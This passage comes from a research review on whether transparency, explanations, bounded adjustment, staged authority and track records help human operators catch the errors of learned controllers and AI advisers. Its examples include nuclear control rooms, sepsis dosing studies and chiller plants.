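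The difference may come from what the crew needs to learn from each display. When a pump won't start, a crew that can see an active interlock knows why and what to do about it. When automation is working through a procedure, the crew has to follow a series of decisions and judge whether the procedure still suits the state of the plant. A status display might show the current step without making that judgement easier.

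A learned controller resembles both kinds of automation. It may change only a few setpoints, as a component controller does, but it chooses them by weighing the condition of the whole plant, which an operator or a written sequence would otherwise do. The third experiment is therefore a reason not to assume that the gains from component displays will carry over, though it doesn't prove that they won't. Skraaning and Jamieson changed the type of automation and the type of display together, so a different design might have worked better. They recommend caution in applying the principle to automation that acts like an agent.

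*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, also reports that displays designed for component-level transparency led to faster responses to minor and major upsets, though this finding may come from the same nuclear experiments.

Crews can also have too much information. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, refer to a 2009 nuclear simulator experiment in which showing operators how the automation worked could overload them and distract them from their main tasks. They expect that trying to show everything about advanced automation would almost certainly do the same.

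They contrast this with two Boeing 737 MAX crashes caused partly by showing pilots too little information. The plane had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. On both flights, the sensor gave false readings and the software kept pushing the nose down. The designers had assumed that MCAS would work reliably in the background, so the cockpit gave pilots no way to work out what it was doing or why. The flight crew manual didn't mention it.

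MCAS was conventional software with a simple purpose. The pilots needed to know that it existed, that it was active and that it was moving the stabiliser, the tail surface that tilts the nose up or down. They didn't need a sophisticated explanation of it. Even without a comparison group, the accidents are strong evidence for that basic level of transparency. They are much weaker evidence on whether an operator who already knows what a controller is doing would benefit from seeing which inputs influenced it.

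Skraaning and colleagues also don't think the accidents prove that all automation should be visible. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids without showing drivers how it works, and they see little reason to make drivers follow the process. But it is hard to judge beforehand which systems are reliable enough to stay in the background, and Boeing got this wrong.

Skraaning and colleagues' review also weakens the case for Chen and colleagues' three levels of transparency, which cover a system's actions, its reasons and its predictions. Experiments on military decision aids sometimes found better performance or trust with more levels, but not consistently. Effects on workload were mostly weak or absent, and the few positive results for situation awareness were small. Researchers assigned similar information to different levels in different experiments, and sometimes in different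 parts of the same display, so designers can't use the results to predict the effect of adding level 2, for example. Skraaning and colleagues add that a baseline condition would have made the tests more informative.

### A learned adviser in a simulated chemical plant

The experiment closest to an ordinary plant control room used students instead of operators. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) recruited 47 people, whom they describe as graduate chemical engineering students with intermediate knowledge of process control. Participants ran a simulated formaldehyde plant and had to handle failures such as a loss of nitrogen pressure in a methanol tank.

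All participants had written procedures on the screen. One group also had a support system that showed the likely cause of a problem and the steps to take. It identified these using a probabilistic model built from the plant's physical equations and expert knowledge. If a step required someone to set a value by hand, a reinforcement learning program calculated the value. As a precaution, the display showed this value only if it fell within a range calculated by the probabilistic model. Otherwise, it showed only the range.

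The group with the support system reacted and recovered faster, followed the operating guidelines more accurately and had fewer alarms. The final consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. Abbas and colleagues scaled most results to a range of 0 to 1 before averaging them, so the comparison doesn't show how many seconds the system saved.

Participants with the support system scored lower on situation awareness than those without it, although Abbas and colleagues list increased awareness among the benefits in their abstract. These participants also opened fewer of the screens that show sections of the plant, and eye tracking showed that they concentrated on the suggestions. This is probably partly why they were quick. Someone who follows a correct suggestion doesn't need to work out what is happening, but may then be less able to notice an incorrect one.

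The experiment can't isolate the effect of transparency because one group had a support system that both explained the fault and recommended an action, while the other group had no support system. Testing the explanation would have required a third group that received the same recommendations without the explanation.

The study also didn't test whether participants could detect errors. Abbas and colleagues treated the learned program's suggestions as optimal and measured how far participants departed from them. Larger departures were associated with slower recovery, which suggests that the advice was generally good. But this scoring would have counted correctly refusing a bad suggestion as an error.

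Advice became harder to use in the most demanding scenario, when many alarms sounded together. Participants had to control a reactor's temperature while someone went to repair a fault elsewhere in the plant, and the recommended setting kept changing. The group given advice became less accurate and reported a heavier workload. Abbas and colleagues suggest either letting the system act by itself in such conditions or leaving the problem to the person. An explanation would have been unlikely to help, since participants already struggled to follow the instructions in time.

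An operator's trust rating may not predict whether they follow a system's advice. One participant preferred the written procedures to the system's suggestions and failed to bring the plant under control, but reported more trust in the system than another participant who had followed its suggestions. Abbas and colleagues interpret the higher rating as a belief that following the suggestions would have led to a better result.

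### Navigators, and the pooled results

Research on ships has focused on whether navigators understand what an autonomous system is doing. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from a system designed to avoid collisions and running aground, and studied how transparency affected their situation awareness, mental workload and task performance. Navigators need to interpret such a display before they can sensibly take over, but they could understand a planned manoeuvre perfectly and still misjudge whether it was safe.

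Broader reviews are more favourable to transparency than the trials with air traffic controllers. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 study of how people comply with automation, reports that two literature reviews, one by van de Merwe and colleagues, found that transparency generally helps people and automation work together smoothly. It also cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues of experiments covering both normal operation and automation failures. In those experiments, transparency greatly improved the accuracy of people and automation working together, moderately improved their speed, and made people depend more on the automation.

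The gain in accuracy may partly come from the increase in dependence. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and a person working alone is right 80% of the time. If the person follows the system on a random half of the decisions, the combined accuracy is 87.5%. If a new display persuades the person to follow it every time, accuracy rises to 95%, but the person now catches none of the system's errors. Sargent and colleagues' result could also reflect better judgement, and their study did include failures. To tell how much of the improvement came from dependence and how much from judgement, we would need separate figures for the system's right and wrong actions.

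## Do explanations help people reject a system's wrong actions?

In an experiment published in 2025, intensive-care doctors stopped 83% of the dangerous doses that researchers had planted in an AI system's advice. All the doctors saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped. Two studies from 2023 compared advice with and without explanations and found almost no difference in doctors' decisions, but neither had agreed right answers to judge those decisions against. Transparency has helped more in some experiments with uncrewed vehicles, where a person can often check a plan against facts on the display.

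### A learned policy for treating sepsis

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Giving far too little or far too much of either can kill the patient, and doctors disagree about the best doses. The task resembles running a plant, because each adjustment affects which ones make sense later and the effects of a poor choice may not show for hours.

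The AI Clinician, developed by Komorowski and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to recommend these doses. It sorts patients into 750 groups by their vital signs and laboratory results. For each group it compares 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. It uses hospital records to estimate how each action affects survival, then recommends the action with the highest estimate as the treatment for the next four hours.

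Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt this system from the records of 18,143 patients and tested it with 24 intensive-care clinicians. Each clinician made decisions about four past patients, with a different display for each:

1. no advice
2. a recommendation in words
3. the recommendation with a chart of the readings that had most influenced how the system classified the patient
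4. the recommendation with five possible treatments, ranked by the system's estimates and coloured by how often doctors had chosen each

The researchers deliberately picked cases in which the system disagreed with what most doctors had done.

On seven-point scales, clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the chart than with words alone, and its effect on their confidence 1.08 points more positive. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time with every version of the advice, compared with 33% without advice. There were only 24 decisions per display, so these rates amount to roughly ten decisions and eight, and the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Everyone also saw the displays in the same order, so the effect of the explanations can't be separated from that of growing familiarity.

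The chart showed why the system had put a patient in a particular group, but not why the recommended treatment should work for that group. One clinician had assumed that the advice was based on the pressure in a large vein near the heart, but the chart listed a waste product in the blood instead, and the clinician spent extra effort guessing where the recommendation came from. Another couldn't see why a low level of that waste product should favour fluids over vasopressors, and rejected the advice. It's unclear whether that was a good decision, because nobody knows which treatment would have been best.

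Clinicians also rejected advice for reasons that a better chart wouldn't have addressed. Eleven said they would have wanted to examine the patient further, for example with ultrasound, to get information the system lacked. Eight expected the system to follow the standard guidelines. Some of the fluid doses it recommended were so low that one clinician compared them to sprinkling water on the patient.

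Half of the clinicians often accepted only part of a recommendation. They might start the fluids but hold back the vasopressor, or agree with the treatment but change the dose. Sivaraman and colleagues call this negotiation and warn that its effect on patients is unknown. Plant operators could have the same problem, because a learned controller chooses settings that work together. For example, it might order colder water from the cooling towers and turn off a chiller. An operator who accepts the colder water but keeps the chiller running creates a combination that neither the operator nor the controller would have chosen.

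### The effect of explanations on doses

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, ran a larger test with 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor prescribed both drugs for 16 patients on a computer. For some patients, the doctors had no extra information. For others, they saw what other doctors had prescribed, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or those doses with a list of the readings that most influenced them. The table shows how far prescriptions moved, in either direction, from those that doctors without extra information gave the same patients.

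| Information shown | Change in fluid (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI recommendation clearly influenced the doctors, but the explanation had no measurable additional effect. Doctors took about 80 seconds per patient with or without an explanation, so they probably didn't study it for long. They rated its usefulness about 2 out of 5 on average, and those ratings didn't predict how closely they followed the explained advice. Several said the readings on the list made little physiological sense.

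Explanations could improve oversight without changing these averages. An explanation might lead doctors to follow good advice more closely and bad advice less closely, and the two effects could cancel out in the average change in dose. To detect this, researchers need to know which recommendations are bad, but neither Nagendran and colleagues nor Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) had a set of agreed correct doses.

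### Deliberately unsafe doses

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inventing the advice. Thirty-eight doctors each treated six simulated patients in a mock intensive-care room, with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, they first chose their own doses, then saw what they believed was an AI system's recommendation. The recommended doses were safe in four cases and extreme in the other two, for example a sharp increase in vasopressor when the patient's blood pressure was already high.

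The researchers then asked whether the doctor would stop the recommendation if the system were about to carry it out automatically. This is the same decision an operator faces when a learned controller has direct control. The doctors stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 44 of the 152 safe ones, which gives

d′ = z(0.83) − z(0.29) ≈ 1.5

The doctors were far better than chance at telling unsafe doses from safe ones, but they still let through about one in six unsafe recommendations.

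The 29% of safe recommendations that doctors stopped are harder to judge, because "safe" only meant that the dose wasn't dangerous, and a doctor might reasonably have preferred another. If these stops were needless, though, they would be a problem in everyday use. In the experiment, 59% of the recommendations that doctors stopped were unsafe. If only 5% of the system's recommendations were unsafe and doctors stopped safe and unsafe ones at the same rates as before, only 13% of the stopped recommendations would be unsafe.

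The published summary gives a more favorable comparison, in which doctors rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. The 92% includes doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion, but the 29% doesn't. Doctors also asked for a senior opinion in 36% of the safe cases. Counted the same way, the figure for safe recommendations must be between 36% and 65%, depending on how often doctors both rejected the recommendation and asked for help. Asking for help is sensible when a dose looks wrong, but it takes up a senior colleague's time.

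The screen showed four kinds of explanation at once:

- how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, by the system's own estimate
- the predicted change in the patient's risk of dying soon
- the five most influential readings
- the three past cases that had most influenced the recommendation

The researchers wrote all of these explanations for an imaginary system. Every doctor had them, so the experiment shows how well doctors catch extreme doses with explanations, but not what difference the explanations made. An experienced doctor could probably recognise many of the planted doses as dangerous from the numbers alone.

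In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses produced usable recordings. Their eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. Almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. The averages for the explanations were 94 and 75, but 19 doctors were too few to establish whether that difference was real.

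Doctors who were using the explanations to find out what was wrong might have looked at them much longer in unsafe cases. But a short look can be enough to notice an implausible reason, so the recordings don't show whether the doctors used the explanations this way. The recordings are better evidence against relying on doctors' opinions of the explanations, because the doctors rated them 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but the ratings for each kind of explanation were unrelated to how much a doctor had looked at it.

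A doctor who stops a dangerous dose can still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues calculated the influence of each recommendation as

(final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

A doctor who first chose 0.10 units of vasopressor, saw a recommendation of 0.40 and ended at 0.16 would score 0.2 for moving a fifth of the way to the recommendation. Scores for safe and unsafe recommendations didn't differ significantly, but because the unsafe doses were more extreme, a similar degree of influence could move a prescription further. Vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, although fluid doses moved less after unsafe advice. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion, which might have corrected some of these changes. A plant operator could make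 the same mistake by rejecting a setpoint of 17 °C as absurd and then entering 20 °C instead of the usual 24 °C.

### Poor advice on difficult cases

Advice that is plausible but wrong is harder to spot than an extreme dose. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested such advice in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They first compared an AI system's recommendations with the treatment that 6,928 past patients had received. The recommendations were better overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians six complex decisions, with one of three types of advice, and judged their decisions by simulated outcomes. "Optimal" here therefore means optimal according to a model.

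Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions. They would have done so in 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. Even if they accepted every optimal recommendation, they must have chosen an optimal treatment despite poor advice in at least 24.5% of all decisions. The advice was poor in 68.2% of decisions, so they corrected at least 36% of the poor recommendations. They may have rejected many more but chosen another poor treatment instead.

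These physicians also did better than those given less prescriptive advice, who chose optimally in 42.9% of decisions. This would surprise anyone who thinks people reason best when a system gives them information and leaves the conclusion to them. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a weak recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment and then adapt the advice instead of just accepting or rejecting it. To study this, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* arranged the possible treatments on a grid and distinguished the treatments the system had mentioned from adjacent ones and more distant ones.

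Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues' *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) argues that researchers have focused too much on whether people accept advice. In the study, 25 physicians thought aloud while using displays with eight kinds of information, such as unusual features of a case or what other doctors had done. The physicians valued information that added to what they already knew and suited the decision they were making. An explanation could therefore help someone reach a better decision without changing how often they accept the system's first choice. For a learned controller, researchers would have to judge the operator's final setting as well as whether the operator overrode the controller.

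### Explained game players

In games, unlike in medicine, researchers can rerun a learned policy and see when it fails. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used agents trained to play the maze game Amidar. The agents seemed to use clever tactics, such as hiding until an enemy had passed, but played much worse when the researchers removed a single enemy. A person who watched only normal games could reasonably have overestimated them.

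The explanation was meant to expose this weakness. One part of the display showed how much the player's estimate of its future score differed from the score it then achieved. Another showed how different the current situation was from anything in the player's training. A third showed whether the player would still reach 75% of its usual score after a change to the maze. In principle, this is what an operator needs, because it shows where the policy is unreliable rather than giving a plausible reason for each move. However, the first measure required playing the game to the end, which an operator in a plant can't do before deciding.

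Eighteen people took part, and the average trust score was 3.32 out of 5 for those who had explanations and 2.60 for those who didn't. The paper's summary calls this difference statistically significant, but the reported test didn't reach the usual threshold (p = 0.058, which fits a one-sided test). Acceptance scores were significantly higher with explanations, at 4.02 compared with 2.67. But the acceptance questions asked whether the interface helped people understand how the player would perform, so the higher score isn't surprising.

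Participants also predicted how well each player would perform from 36 still images. Those with explanations did only slightly better, even though they had about 15 minutes of training and the others had less than five. This measure was the closest to oversight and showed the smallest benefit, but with so few participants, a real benefit could have gone undetected.

The motorway experiment by Menkes and colleagues was more encouraging. People who had seen a well-chosen summary of a car's behaviour were better at picking the scene in which to take over. The type of fault may explain part of the difference. The car drove badly only in the leftmost lane, so participants could learn one visible warning sign. The Amidar players could fail after many kinds of small change, and a still image doesn't give people a single sign to look for.

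### When an explanation makes bad advice more convincing

An explanation can make people more willing to accept advice without helping them judge it. Nagendran and colleagues describe an experiment outside medicine in which AI advice influenced people more when it came with an explanation, but poor explanations were as persuasive as good ones. The participants may have found it reassuring that the system could give any reason. Nagendran and colleagues also cite a study of a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs, in which explanations didn't protect clinicians from recommendations that the researchers had deliberately made bad.

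Sivaraman and colleagues' 2023 paper cites several studies in which explanations increased trust in a system even when that trust was unwarranted. Such explanations make operators less willing to override the system without making them better at telling its wrong actions from its right ones.

Some added transparency did improve people's decisions in other experiments, including the RoboLeader convoy study and the two mission-planning studies. These are among the strongest results in favour of transparency because they concern people's decisions rather than their opinions of the display.

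Mission plans may suit transparency particularly well. Suppose a planner recommends sending a boat to a site 30 nautical miles away, and the boat has to arrive within an hour. If the display shows that the boat's top speed is 20 knots, the operator can work out in seconds that the trip will take 90 minutes, without knowing how the planner chose the boat. A list of the inputs that influenced the planner most would be much less useful, even if it were accurate.

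Sargent and colleagues found an average gain in accuracy across experiments with very different tasks. Some of those experiments may have used displays that let people check an action, but the designer of a chiller display can't infer from the average whether their display will allow this. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* describes the effects of explanations and similar information on reliance and performance as mixed and inconsistent across studies.

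### Telling people about a system's limitations

Designers can also explain a system's weaknesses before people start using it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, a preregistered study of 418 people in the UK. Participants looked at 15 images of skin lesions, each with an AI system's melanoma score, a reliability score for that prediction, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Everyone saw the same display, but the introductions differed. Some people saw no example predictions, while others saw examples made with high confidence, low confidence or both. One group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction.

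For each image, participants rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy. The researchers compared these ratings with the system's actual performance on the images each person had seen. Only the warning about limitations reliably affected how well the ratings matched performance, and it did so on only some measures, mainly in comparison with the group that had seen no examples. Whether the example predictions were confident or unconfident made no difference.

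Ventura and colleagues conclude that the images people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of images accounted for about 31% of the variation in how closely trust ratings matched the system's performance, while the introduction accounted for about 3%. But part of that gap may come from how they measured the match. If two groups both give a trust rating of 70%, and the system was right for 60% of the first group's images and 80% of the second's, the first group counts as trusting too much and the second as trusting too little. The gap was much smaller in the trust ratings themselves, where the set of images accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the introduction for a further 5.4%.

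The participants didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases. This is weak evidence about operators who can see what happens after each action, because the participants never learned which predictions were correct. They also gave ratings instead of deciding whether to accept a prediction, so we can't tell from the study whether a warning would have led them to reject more of the wrong ones.

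Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue against trying to earn users' trust with explanations that a second, simpler model produces after the fact. If the second model matched the original completely, people could read it instead, and the original would no longer be opaque. If it doesn't match completely, the explanation is either wrong in places or of unknown accuracy. They would rather have qualified experts test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real results. In their view, verified performance can be enough for people to rely on a system even if nobody understands how it works.

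The argument is strong against a surrogate meant to stand in for a whole policy, but weaker against an answer to one narrow question. A program can establish that a controller would have kept the usual setpoint at a wet-bulb temperature of 19 °C by feeding it that value and recording its output. This answer leaves out nearly everything else about the policy, but it is correct. Even if experts test a controller's outputs thoroughly in March, they may not know whether it is acting soundly in August with a broken sensor, so somebody has to judge individual actions during operation.

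### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies makes sense if one considers what it costs to check an action. Checking is worthwhile on average when

p × q × L > k

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, q is the chance that the check would reveal the harm, L is the loss this would prevent and k is the cost of the check. Suppose that 2% of a controller's actions are harmful, a check reveals 60% of them, and each one caught saves $500. A check is then worth $6 on average. If an operator's time costs $48 an hour, a ten-minute investigation costs $8 and isn't worth it, but a one-minute look at 80 cents is.

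An explanation helps if it makes checking an action quicker or more likely to reveal the harm. The lists of influential readings in the sepsis studies probably did neither. A doctor who learns that a waste product in the blood influenced the dose still has to work out whether the dose is right, and now also why the waste product mattered. Newen and colleagues showed people which handwritten digits an image classifier was uncertain about. Anyone can see whether a digit is badly written, so people could judge whether the uncertainty made sense.

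Doctors who read X-rays can also compare an AI system's claim with the image. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* argues that researchers should record whether people return to the original evidence, because their final answer doesn't show whether they checked it. In a cooling plant, researchers could likewise record whether the operator looked at the weather report or the power meters before leaving an unusual setpoint in place.

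Expertise affects what people can check, but experts still follow some bad advice. *Just Following AI Orders* asked clinicians and non-experts whether to send medical or police help to people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions showed no bias without advice, but prescriptive recommendations from a biased algorithm influenced both groups. In a study of skin conditions cited by Nagendran and colleagues, only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice. In chest X-ray studies they also cite, specialists were much better than non-specialists at rejecting bad advice, though some still followed it. Explanations in these studies improved the accuracy of non-specialists but not of specialists.

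An explanation may be most useful to people who know enough to understand it but not enough to spot the error alone. In the unsafe-dose experiment, junior doctors stopped dangerous recommendations nearly as often as senior doctors, but they asked for a second opinion, which could prompt them to reconsider, 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior doctors. Long experience can also lead people to dismiss a system without considering its advice. In Sivaraman and colleagues' 2023 study, seven of the 24 clinicians never let the advice change a decision, often because they were already confident in their own.

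The time available limits every kind of check. The doctors in the mock intensive-care room took about five minutes per patient and had no deadline. Air traffic controllers and plant operators often have far less time for each action.

The system's error rate also affects how often a check catches a harmful action. In the unsafe-dose experiment, a third of the recommendations were dangerous, so the doctors soon had reason to be suspicious. In the example above, if only one action in 1,000 were harmful instead of one in 50, a check would be worth 30 cents on average, and even the one-minute look would cost more than it saved. Operators who learn this from experience will stop reading the explanations, even if the explanations worked well in a trial with many planted faults.

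## What besides explanation leads operators to override at the right times?

People are much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its output a little. Allowing such changes is among the best-tested alternatives to explanation, but the experiments mostly measure willingness to use an algorithm, not skill at catching its mistakes. There is stronger evidence that people time their interventions better when they are asked for their own judgement before seeing the advice, or when they can learn how accurate they are themselves. The case for staged authority and override logs rests more on argument than on experiments.

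### Limited adjustment

An operator who has seen a controller make mistakes may have to choose between accepting its whole plan and switching it off. Letting the operator adjust the plan within limits adds a middle option. In the chiller plant where the learned controller sets condenser water to 21 °C instead of the usual 24 °C, the operator could move the setpoint by up to 1 °C and leave the controller running.

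Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test from nine facts about each student. Participants could use a statistical model's forecasts instead of their own, but knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus. In the first experiment, 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. That rose to 76% when they could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

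In a second experiment, with 816 people, the size of the permitted change hardly mattered:

| Permitted change (percentiles) | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| Up to 2 | 68% | 1.33 |
| Up to 5 | 71% | 2.61 |
| Up to 10 | 71% | 5.00 |

In a third experiment, people chose a method for a second round after learning how well they had done in the first. Those who made limited adjustments had an average error of 17.90 percentiles, about the same as the untouched model's 18.20. The error was 20.25 for those who made unlimited adjustments and 24.50 for those who relied on their own forecasts. Because people chose their own method, these groups may have differed in skill. But the researchers had randomly assigned who was offered limited or unlimited adjustment, and those offered the limited option did better.

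The model was much more accurate than the participants, so any rule that kept them close to it was likely to help. The experiments don't show that people corrected the right forecasts. Sele and Chugunova (2024) examined this directly in *Putting a human in the loop*. Their 292 participants did the same task, but chose between recommendations from an algorithm and equally accurate ones from another person. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept the recommendation, and seven percentage points more often when they could adjust it. However, they were less likely to adjust recommendations with larger errors, and when they did, they tended to change them by less. They received no feedback that could have taught them to do better.

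Limiting the size of adjustments reduces both the harm from bad corrections and the benefit of good ones. Suppose on a dry day the plant saves 30 kW at 21 °C and 24 kW at 22 °C. An operator who raises the setpoint by 1 °C loses 6 kW of savings, while one who returns it to 24 °C loses all 30 kW. But on the humid day when the wet-bulb sensor sticks, the towers can't reach 22 °C either, so the operator still needs an unrestricted override.

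Operators will make some pointless adjustments. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* cites research in which people made small changes to forecasts to claim ownership of them, and other research in which they saw patterns in random variation. A narrow limit on the size of adjustments keeps any harm from such changes small. The controller should also recalculate its other settings after an adjustment, because they may not suit the new value. Luo and colleagues' chiller controller could do this by discarding the candidate actions that don't match the operator's value and picking the best of the rest.

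### Controllers tuned to the operator

Engineers can also make the controller behave more like the operator, which addresses distrust of unfamiliar strategies. One way is to choose the setpoint a that maximises

G(a) − λ|a − h|

where G(a) is the predicted saving, h is the operator's usual setpoint and λ is the penalty for each degree of difference. Suppose the predicted savings are 14 kW at 23 °C, 24 kW at 22 °C and 30 kW at 21 °C. With a penalty of 8 kW per degree, the controller chooses 22 °C and gives up a fifth of the saving. With a penalty of 15 kW per degree, it chooses 24 °C and saves nothing.

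People resist advice that conflicts with their habits. *Algorithm Aversion*, a field study on a large ridesharing platform, found that drivers were less likely to follow an algorithm's advice on where to go when it conflicted with their own experience of that place and time, or with what other drivers were doing. The study doesn't show that advice matching their habits would have led to better decisions. Matching is also difficult, as MAHALO's unconvincing personal models showed.

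When a controller stays close to the usual settings, its faults can go unnoticed. With the stuck sensor, an order for 21 °C at least looks odd. A controller pulled towards 24 °C might instead order 23 °C, which nobody would question even though the towers can't reach that either.

It is safer to let operators tune priorities, such as how much energy the plant should use to avoid an extra pump start, because the controller can still find unfamiliar ways of meeting them. One person should set these priorities for the whole plant. Otherwise the controller's behaviour would change with every shift, and operators would find it harder to learn what is normal.

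### Constraints written with operators

Operators sometimes override a controller to enforce a rule that nobody gave it. Developers can prevent these overrides by writing the constraints with facility managers, as they did in the DeepMind and Trane trials, but people find it easier to recognise an unacceptable situation than to list them all. Engineers could therefore replay simulated days, ask operators to stop the replay wherever they would intervene, and treat each stop as a candidate constraint.

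Joint constraints are useful because the controller then proposes fewer actions that operators would be right to stop. They shouldn't be judged by how much they raise acceptance. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* found that people used an algorithm more when they could change its output, but that influence over its design had only a limited effect. Constraints also reduce savings, and engineers can estimate the loss by running the simulator with and without each one. If a limit reduces savings by 5% and nobody can remember why it exists, the plant can probably relax it.

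### Staged authority

Operators have good reason to distrust a controller that nobody has tested on their plant. A staged introduction gives the controller more authority only after it passes a test that everyone knows in advance. For the chiller plant, the stages might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Stage | What the controller may do | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Calculate actions that nobody carries out | Four weeks, some of them hot, without an order that would break a limit |
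| Adviser | Propose actions for the operator to accept or reject | Operators reject at least 40 of 50 planted faults and at most 10% of sound proposals |
| Bounded authority | Set the water between 22 and 26 °C without asking | Lower energy use than the rules over eight weeks of alternating days, and a working fallback in every drill |
| Wider authority | Use the full range | None, but a serious failure or major retraining sends the controller back a stage |

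Shadow running can reveal impossible commands, software faults and missing constraints at no risk. It can't show whether the controller saves energy, because the rules still run the plant and nobody sees what the controller's actions would have done.

A controller with a clean record may also still fail fairly often. If it has no failures in n independent trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The five-minute steps in a four-week record aren't independent, since a stuck sensor can spoil a whole afternoon. If each day counts as one trial, 28 clean days are compatible with a failure on one day in nine. Treating all 8,064 steps as independent would understate the limit, putting it at one failure in about 2,700 steps.

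Retzlaff and colleagues recommend a similar sequence for reinforcement learning in general. Before deployment, domain experts decide whether the system is ready, needs more training or is solving the wrong problem, and developers can return to an earlier phase at any point. Experience may also reduce distrust. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) had people forecast whether a share price would rise or fall over 40 rounds. Participants could use an algorithm that was right 70% of the time, usually much more often than their own intuition, and their aversion to it fell as they received feedback. Operators learn less from the same number of rounds if nobody can tell whether each setpoint was right.

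Staging delays the savings, and Google's data-centre operators complained that the advisory stage was hard work. But staging helps with accountability, because a manager who signs off a stage shares responsibility for the controller's actions within that stage's limits. An operator who leaves the controller on can then point to the test it passed.

### A track record for conditions like the present

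A controller may do well in mild weather and badly on hot, busy days, so its average performance is a poor guide to whether to trust it now. A display could instead find past hours with similar load and outdoor temperature, and show that the controller saved an average of 26 kW over 40 such hours but used more energy than the rules in six of them.

People need something to compare an algorithm's error figures with. Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, asked 288 students to forecast share prices, then let them revise each forecast after seeing an algorithm's. One group learned that the algorithm's average error was 4.9%, and another that it was 18.4%. Both groups moved about halfway towards its forecasts (52% and 47% of the distance). Other participants first made ten practice forecasts and learned that their own error was about 8%.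 They moved 44% of the way towards the good algorithm's forecasts, but only 17% towards the bad one's. Those who saw the bad algorithm still ended up with less accurate forecasts than they had started with.

In a plant, the natural comparison for the learned controller is the fallback controller's record in the same conditions. Operators have to run the fallback occasionally to keep that record current. Running it one day in ten would give up roughly a tenth of the savings.

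Narrowing the record to similar conditions makes it more relevant but leaves fewer cases. The experiment by Tse and colleagues shows how a small sample can mislead. In the ten practice forecasts, the bad algorithm happened to have an error of only 10.1%. Participants who had seen this result chose the algorithm's forecast over their own 28% of the time, compared with 20% for those who had seen only their own results.

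The record can also come from the wrong conditions. With the wet-bulb sensor stuck at 15 °C, the display would retrieve results from dry days and show an excellent record on a humid afternoon. The display should therefore use a separate weather report to select past hours. It should also mark when engineers last retrained the controller, since earlier results came from a different policy.

A good record may make operators less attentive. If the screen shows that the controller has run well for 40 hours, they have less reason to look out of the window. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which better AI gives people less reason to make an effort, so a person may achieve less with a very good algorithm than with a weaker one.

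### Training on the controller's failures

Operators usually see a new controller working well, so its first serious failure may be the first they have to recognise. In failure training, they see earlier mistakes and practise taking over in a simulator. Menkes and colleagues cite experiments in which people worked better with an AI system once they had an accurate idea of when it made errors.

The pilot for their own motorway study shows that dramatic examples can mislead. When a summary of the simulated car's driving included collisions, participants tended to associate the car with other collision scenes, whatever its speed or lane changes. They remembered the crash rather than the behaviour that distinguished one policy from another. An operator who sees a video of fans wasting power at 21 °C might likewise conclude that 21 °C is always wrong.

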